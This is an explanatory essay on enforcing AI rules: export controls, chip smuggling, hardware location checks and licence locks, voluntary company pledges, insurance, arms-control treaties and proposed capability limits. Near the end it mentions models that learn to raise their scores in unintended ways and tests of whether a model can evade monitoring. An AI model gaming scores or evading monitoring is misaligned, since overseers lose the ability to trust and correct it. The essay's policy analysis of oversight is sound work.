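When BIS submitted its 2027 budget request, it had 25 export control officers abroad and asked for over 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. It also requested 290 new special agents, and 1,077 positions in all. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) gives the total request as $450 million, up from the $235 million that Congress approved for 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the agency's investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026).

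Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries during the 2025 financial year, about 88% of them by officers stationed abroad. Split among 25 officers, those would be about 65 checks each, and the officers have to inspect all kinds of controlled products, not just AI chips. Penalties nevertheless grew from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

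Inspectors also have to recognise what they are looking at. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two others with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the men allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion of servers, at least $510 million of which allegedly went to China. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports that the indictment accuses them of setting out dummy servers in Super Micro's packaging to get through inspections while the real ones were on their way to China. PIP's staff deceived TÜV's inspectors in a similar way by hiding the industrial silicone. The Super Micro executive has pleaded not guilty, and the company faces no charges.

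In another case, in October, prosecutors accused a California businessman of smuggling servers with $300 million worth of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore. He could face more than 20 years in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. In November 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) described a case against four people over a much smaller shipment that included at least 50 Nvidia H200 chips. These cases show that the authorities sometimes act, but nobody knows how many smugglers they miss.

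Congress may soon make it harder for BIS to ignore a tip. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that whistleblowers would receive 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, protection against retaliation, and updates every 30 days during an investigation. On a fine of $252 million, which one chip equipment maker agreed to pay this year, the reward would be $25 million to $76 million. BIS would still decide which reports were credible and whether to punish anyone, but an employee expecting that much money would very likely complain if nothing happened.

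### What a provider gains by looking away

A cloud company's largest customers are the ones it would have to report. Suppose a provider earns a profit of $500 million a year from one developer and discovers that the developer has broken a rule. If a report has a one in five chance of driving the developer to a rival, the provider would lose an expected $100 million a year by reporting. Fines as small as SB 1047's would not change its decision, even if the authorities were certain to discover that it had not reported the violation.

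Some cloud providers depend heavily on one developer. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future commercial sales. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent it computing power. Heim and colleagues warned that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both profit from the developer's rapid progress. Google and Meta train their models in their own data centres, so each would be reporting on itself.

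Chip suppliers may find it easier to refuse a customer. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell the same chips to somebody else. Suppliers can also act quickly, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under investigation for possible export violations. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the following month, long before any court could have punished the company.

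Nvidia has also begun to make rules for its customers. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia told data centres this November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. A data centre that disobeys might lose its supply of chips, which would probably hurt more than a fine. But the rule would allow a data centre to do 49% of its business with Chinese companies, which for a large one could be many times the government's threshold.

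A company that enforces rules voluntarily can also make exceptions. Nvidia signed the White House accord but has fought some export restrictions, and it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the Chinese region in the three months to October, according to Eastland. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed and returned 11 days later. Customers and officials now have reason to ask who at Nvidia decides which buyers are trustworthy, whether or not those ties affected a sale.

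### Who would check the provider, and with what

Heim and colleagues recognised that a government that relied on compute providers would have to inspect them too. They suggested spot checks, a whistleblower scheme, and a registry of advanced chip sales and transfers. Providers might also need a licence, and could lose their supply of chips if they broke the rules.

An inspector could check a provider's records against those of its chip supplier and electricity company. Suppose a provider declares that it has 10,000 H100 chips, which would draw about 14 megawatts with servers and cooling. If Nvidia's records show that it shipped 50,000 chips to the site, and the electricity meter reads 70 megawatts, the provider has under-reported its chips. To deceive the inspector, the provider would need help from both companies, which have little to gain from the lie.

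These comparisons can reveal hidden chips, but they reveal much less about how the customer used them. A data centre can draw 70 megawatts whether its chips are training a new model or answering questions from millions of users. To tell the difference, the inspector would need detailed readings of chip activity and network traffic, which only the provider has. She could compare those readings with the developer's account of its training runs, but if the provider and developer are partners, they could agree on a false story.

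Checking is hardest when the developer owns the data centre, because there is no rental bill. Google also designs many of its own chips, so there are no supplier's sales records for those. The inspector could still ask the electricity company and the factory that made the chips. For other information, she would have to examine the developer's systems directly, as an outside auditor would.

### Chips that help to prove where they are

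Hardware could do some of this checking. To test a chip's location, a trusted computer sends it a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 4 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 600 kilometres away. A computer in Singapore could use this test to confirm that a chip was in or near Malaysia. If a smuggler had moved the chip to Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds, and the smuggler could delay it but not get it below that minimum.

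A location check would have been useful against dummy servers, which have no chips to send a reply. But a reply may be late or missing for an innocent reason, such as a power cut, so someone still has to inspect the site. The check also can't detect remote use, because a chip in Malaysia sends the same reply whoever is renting it.

Nvidia had not publicly confirmed that such checks were feasible, and in March 2026 an industry group it belongs to called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him that tracking was feasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software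 that can track its chips' location for government audits (Eastland).

The Chip Security Act would require some way of verifying whether chips had been diverted, but not necessarily a location check. Regular inspections could be enough under the version that a House committee approved 42 to 0 in March. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so a smuggler might know when to expect them. This is a good objection, given what happened with the dummy servers.

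That version would also require chip companies to report credible information about diverted chips, and would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the security requirement. The Secretary of Commerce could waive some of the rules to protect American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). An official whose department also promotes exports would therefore often make the final decision.

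### A chip that needs a licence

A more ambitious device would prevent the violation. Suppose the invented state puts a lock in every advanced chip. The chip can do small jobs freely, but it needs a valid digital licence to join a large training run. The licence is a short message that the licensing office has signed with a secret key. It covers one developer and expires after 90 days. If a developer skips its virus test, the office doesn't renew the licence, and the chips stop doing large training runs when it expires. Nobody has to sue the developer or collect a fine, so the lock, like Hurwicz's tyre-slashing spikes, seems to work without a human enforcer.

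But an official still has to judge who should get a licence, because the lock can't detect whether the developer ran its tests. The lock does make training without a licence much harder than an ordinary licence does.

Somebody also has to keep the key, and anyone who stole it could license any run. The state could divide the key among five officials and require any three of them to sign, so that a thief would have to rob or bribe three people. But any three officials could then license a friend's dangerous project together, or halt every large training run in the state by refusing to sign.

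Finally, somebody has to check that nobody has broken the locks. Random inspection would be effective because a large run needs many chips. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips and its owner has tampered with 1,000 of them. An inspector who tests 100 chips at random has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that is unlocked. Her chance falls to zero if the owner chooses the chips for her, or if the unlocked ones are in a building she doesn't know about. Many advanced chips already in use also have no such lock, and they would take years to wear out.

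With such a lock, the state would need honest people in only a few important posts, which may be easier to arrange than honest behaviour at every data centre. But whoever supervises those people would be the last enforcer, and would have far more power than an attorney general with a $1 million fine.

This concentration of power is one reason to object to such locks. An enemy who obtained the key or found a flaw in the lock might be able to disable chips that hospitals and banks rely on, and hardware flaws can be very hard to fix after the chips have been sold. Nvidia argued in 2025 that chips should not have "kill switches" for this reason. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act did not require remote shutdown.

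Privacy is another difficulty, since a competitor can learn a lot about a developer's plans from the size and timing of a training run. Heim and colleagues hoped that *confidential computing* would help. Protected parts of a chip can use it to prove one fact about a job, such as how many operations it used, without revealing the code or data. In 2024 nobody had fully tested it for this purpose in commercial use.

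Foreign buyers may not trust the lock. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip it had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. A hospital in Brazil or a laboratory in France might have similar worries if American officials held the key. Heim and colleagues considered selling the best chips only to countries that agreed to oversee their use, but warned that this could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies made the best chips. Buyers might well choose a Chinese chip without an American lock if it were nearly as good.

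## Pledges and international agreements with no enforcer above them

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies promised President Trump that they would control and audit their own models. No law required the promise, and no official has the job of enforcing it.

A *pledge* is a public promise that gives nobody a legal right to have it kept. Suppose Alder, the developer in the invented state, promises to test whether each new model can help users work with dangerous viruses. The value of that promise depends partly on its legal form.

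| Form | Who can change it | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Alder alone | Anyone can complain, but nobody can sue on the promise itself |
| Contract with a customer | Alder and the customer together | The customer, in court |
| Statute | The legislature | Whoever the statute names |
| Treaty between states | The states that joined it | The other states, though seldom in a court |

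A statute binds Alder whether or not Alder agrees to it, while a treaty binds the invented state, which usually has to pass its own law before the treaty affects Alder.

### The White House accord

The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI, were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX), and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

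1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, and stops them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls and the monitoring.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The chain of oversight ends inside the company. The company hires the auditor, and a committee of its own directors reads the auditor's report. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish a report or send it to the government. Shareholders elect the directors, but Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

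*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that Trump said the companies would be "policing each other". But the accord gives no company a right to see another's audits. The companies agreed only to meet regularly to set standards, and *US AI accord* (Kumari) notes that they did not choose a common auditor or a single way of testing models.

When a reporter asked whether the accord was binding, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). He also called it "almost like a constitution". The comparison is poor because the accord, unlike a constitution, creates no offices with powers over one another. Trump set up a federal AI task force a few days later, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing giving it a role in enforcing the pledge.

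#### The case for self-policing and against it

The companies know their own models better than any official, and they can start checking them without waiting for Congress. The accord's outside auditors are due a year before the first compulsory audits in Illinois. Zuckerberg argued that several layers of review should give people more confidence in the technology, though he called the accord "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, points out that existing law already punishes companies for negligence. Safety advocates reply in The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* that such laws apply only after the damage is done.

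In the accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements for the US committee that screens foreign investment, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a government lawyer would immediately strike out both words. The law required his committee's agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. A later sentence of the accord is firmer, stating that the companies are "committed to doing this", but it sets no penalty for failing to.

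The AI governance researcher Luiza Jarovsky points out in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that key terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" are also undefined. A company could therefore adopt very weak controls and truthfully report that they were working as intended. Representative Ro Khanna welcomes outside auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency. That would at least get their findings outside the company, although the agency might ignore them.

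Many of the same companies made similar promises to President Biden in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those promises, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew voluntary pledges would not be enough and so followed them with an executive order, which Trump revoked.

#### The deadlines of 3 December

CNA quotes the dates the White House announced on 3 December for carrying out the accord. The companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

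The auditor may therefore be in place a month before the standards, and the weakest wording applies to the committee at the top. But the dates make the pledge much easier to check. In January a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have to say so or avoid the question.

### When a company changes its own promise

In its best-known pledge, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Dropping them required only the approval of its own leadership and board.

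Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. In its new policy, Anthropic promised to disclose more about risks. It kept the possibility of a delay, mainly if it led the race and its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The reasoning is respectable, because the public may be worse off if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its customers and staff. Withdrawing a promise openly is also more honest than breaking it secretly. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A commitment to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, so a company that drops it because pausing would now hurt has removed most of its value.

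In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's wider "race to the top" strategy, in which it adopts responsible practices and encourages rivals to copy them. He argues that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which leads others to race too, and he considers its standards "woefully inadequate".

In November Anthropic announced that it was postponing the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can see when training starts. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait.

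### Laws against false statements

A company can break the law by lying about whether it has kept a voluntary pledge. Facebook did not have to promise its users privacy, but in 2011 the FTC accused it of telling them they could keep their information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook accepted an order not to mislead them again, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

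The penalty was large, but it came eight years after the first complaint, and the original deception had brought no fine. The FTC can also choose not to act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead Trump's AI task force, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). He therefore has to police the companies while also promoting American leadership in AI.

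These laws work best on statements of fact. "We have hired an independent auditor" is much easier to prove false than "we believe each company should hire an auditor." California's SB 53 expressly forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their safety frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

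Securities law makes investors possible enforcers too. Anthropic listed its shares in November, and Tech Trenches notes that the company's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in training a new model. If that statement was untrue and investors lost money as a result, they could sue without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive them. But investors' interests differ from the public's, because a skipped safety test that raises profits may never hurt shareholders, even if it endangers everyone else.

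Laws protecting investors can lead to large payments over safety failures, but in the case of Boeing's 737 MAX, the payments came only after two crashes. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay the SEC $200 million over misleading statements about the plane's safety. Shareholders had also sued the directors for failing to oversee safety, and a Delaware judge let the case proceed, partly because the board had no committee responsible for safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. The case gives the accord's board committee some legal importance, because a director who ignores an auditor's written warning would find it hard to plead ignorance.

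### Customers who can insist

A customer can turn a developer's pledge into a contractual obligation. A bank that rents a model could require the developer to follow its own safety framework, and could reserve the right to cancel and recover losses if the developer doesn't. Most customers are too small to negotiate such terms, and none has much reason to pay to protect strangers from a virus.

The federal government is large enough to require the accord's four layers in every contract for a frontier model. A supplier that knowingly lied about complying in order to get paid could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. An employee who knew about the lie could sue in the government's name and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Enforcement would then no longer depend entirely on an official starting a case, although the government can ask a court to dismiss the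 employee's suit.

Governments can use their buying power to demand less caution from AI companies as well as more. In early 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its contractual limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and moved to end its business with it when Anthropic refused.

### Insurance and the chain above the insurer

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a financial reason to check the developer. It can charge careless developers more, demand an audit or refuse to cover them. But the insurer usually passes part of the risk to a *reinsurer*, a company that insures insurers, which reduces its own reason to check.

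Suppose an insurer covers Alder for $1 billion. A $2 million audit would reduce the chance of a full payout from 2% to 1.5%, which saves $5 million on average. If the insurer keeps the whole risk, the audit is worth buying. If it has passed 90% of the risk to a reinsurer, its own share of the saving is only $500,000, and it will skip the audit unless the reinsurer insists on one. The reinsurer probably should insist, because it would save $4.5 million on average.

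Reinsurers can also leave the market. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they largely stopped covering terrorism in the United States, and in 2002 Congress agreed that the government would share insurers' losses from very large attacks. The government does not charge insurers a premium in advance, so it cannot use lower premiums to reward insurers that insist on precautions.

American nuclear law gives each reactor operator a financial reason to worry about the others' safety. Each reactor site must have about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Congress could impose the same arrangement on the few frontier AI developers, though they would need access to one another's safety records for it to work well.

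For damage above $16 billion, the law leaves Congress to decide what to do. Taxpayers, including some of the accident's victims, would probably pay much of the bill. For AI, there may be no insurance to begin with, because developers generally do not have to insure against catastrophes and some insurers exclude AI from their policies. A developer also cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a $1 trillion liability deters it little more than the threat of bankruptcy.

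### How states hold one another to agreements

A court can order a developer to pay damages for breaking a contract, but states can seldom get such a remedy against one another. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its authority, and any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto Council action against itself. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, are both permanent members.

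Even with no enforcer above them, states keep many agreements because each wants the others to keep them too. They are in a repeated game in which the players are also the enforcers. If one state seriously breaches a two-party treaty, international law allows the other to suspend or end it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how an agreement with no enforcer above it can work for many years and then fail. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

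The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their missiles and bases, and inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed and visited other sites at short notice, so neither side had to trust the other's word. Because a Soviet factory at Votkinsk made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, up to 30 American inspectors could live beside it and check what left the gates. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. If either side had expelled the inspectors, the other could have done the same and would have taken the expulsion as a sign of cheating.

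The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as its terms provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of its own violations. With no inspectors or judge to settle the dispute, they argued for almost five years. The United States then gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended in August 2019. American officials also complained that the treaty left China, which had never joined, free to build such missiles.

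Withdrawal was the strongest penalty in the treaty, and it freed Russia from the ban it had allegedly broken. The threat of withdrawal deters a state only if that state still values the other side's restraint. Inspection can do more because it can expose a breach before the violator gains much from it.

### What an AI agreement would need

Inspectors at Votkinsk could measure missiles, but inspectors at a data centre would have to establish what the chips were doing. They would also have to do it quickly, because a frontier training run may last only about three months and a visit every six months could miss it. Permanent inspectors with access to readings from the chips would be much more likely to detect the run, at least in data centres they knew about.

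China and the United States have no such agreement on AI. Their presidents met in Washington in September, and Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, calls the meeting a possible "fatal blunder" because it produced no safety deal. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact needs shared warning signs, enforceable brakes, and confidence on each side that the other is also constrained. Countries don't need to trust each other if the inspections are good enough, as the missile treaty showed for thirteen years.

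The United States might be able to slow down without a pact. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each model for another six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from it. These estimates are uncertain, but if roughly right, fear of China is a weaker reason to reject domestic rules than politicians often assume.

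### The Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that its members agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
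- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

G20 leaders would sign the compact at a summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Britain's AI Security Institute will first publish draft technical standards. A G20 declaration is normally a political promise, so unless the members write a treaty, the compact will be a pledge between governments.

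The third guardrail could provide the inspection. Britain has offered other countries the institute's expertise, and the institute already tests American models. In LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, Darren Jones, a former minister, suggests that this special access is partly why Britain wants to stay close to the United States. But the institute needs the developers' consent to test their models, which puts it in a weak position to accuse them.

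The first guardrail is hard to verify even with full access. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Reciprocity is also weak, because most G20 members have no frontier developer to restrain. They could threaten to keep unsafe models out of their markets, but each would lose useful products and might annoy the US government. Several large markets acting together would have more influence. More than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, already support a separate initiative led by Norway and Finland, though Burnham did not join it.

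The larger obstacle is that Trump does not want such an agreement. He told the United Nations in September that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. The compact could still be useful without him if it produced common standards for reporting incidents that countries could write into their own laws, but it could not make an American developer comply in the United States.

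### Limits on how capable AI may become

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of agreement on the same day as Burnham. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing one.

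They want to measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives equal probability to ten possible next words has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called *loss*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested the measure a week earlier and published the company's own figures.

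Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people does not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code that outsiders cannot check, and Pachocki accepts that comparisons between laboratories are difficult.

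Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but doubted that loss alone could serve as a limit. Loss is measured after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and write code, which can greatly improve it without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese report on the reply, gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The last column shows Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

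| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to raise their scores in unintended ways.

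Counting operations has a similar weakness, because the count evidently misses some very capable models. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act. A single larger model can still bring a developer under those laws.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI speeds up AI research. He also suggested resident outside auditors and a waiting period before a company uses a new model internally to develop its successor. The auditors would resemble the inspectors at Votkinsk if they could report to the other companies or to a government.

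The companies need something like this for the same reason states do. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety, and complained that a company that slows down alone cannot know whether the others are slowing down too. If OpenAI later crossed an agreed limit, Anthropic's most obvious response would be to cross it too, which would increase the danger the limit was meant to reduce.

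Anthropic also could not count on a court to hold OpenAI to the agreement. American competition law restricts rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Congress could exempt a safety agreement from that law or impose the limits itself.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers legislation. According to Diario TI, he wants public agencies or licensed testers to be able to block the training or deployment of a model, and he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Under such a law, OpenAI could not release itself from the limit by changing its policy, and Anthropic would not have to race to punish OpenAI.
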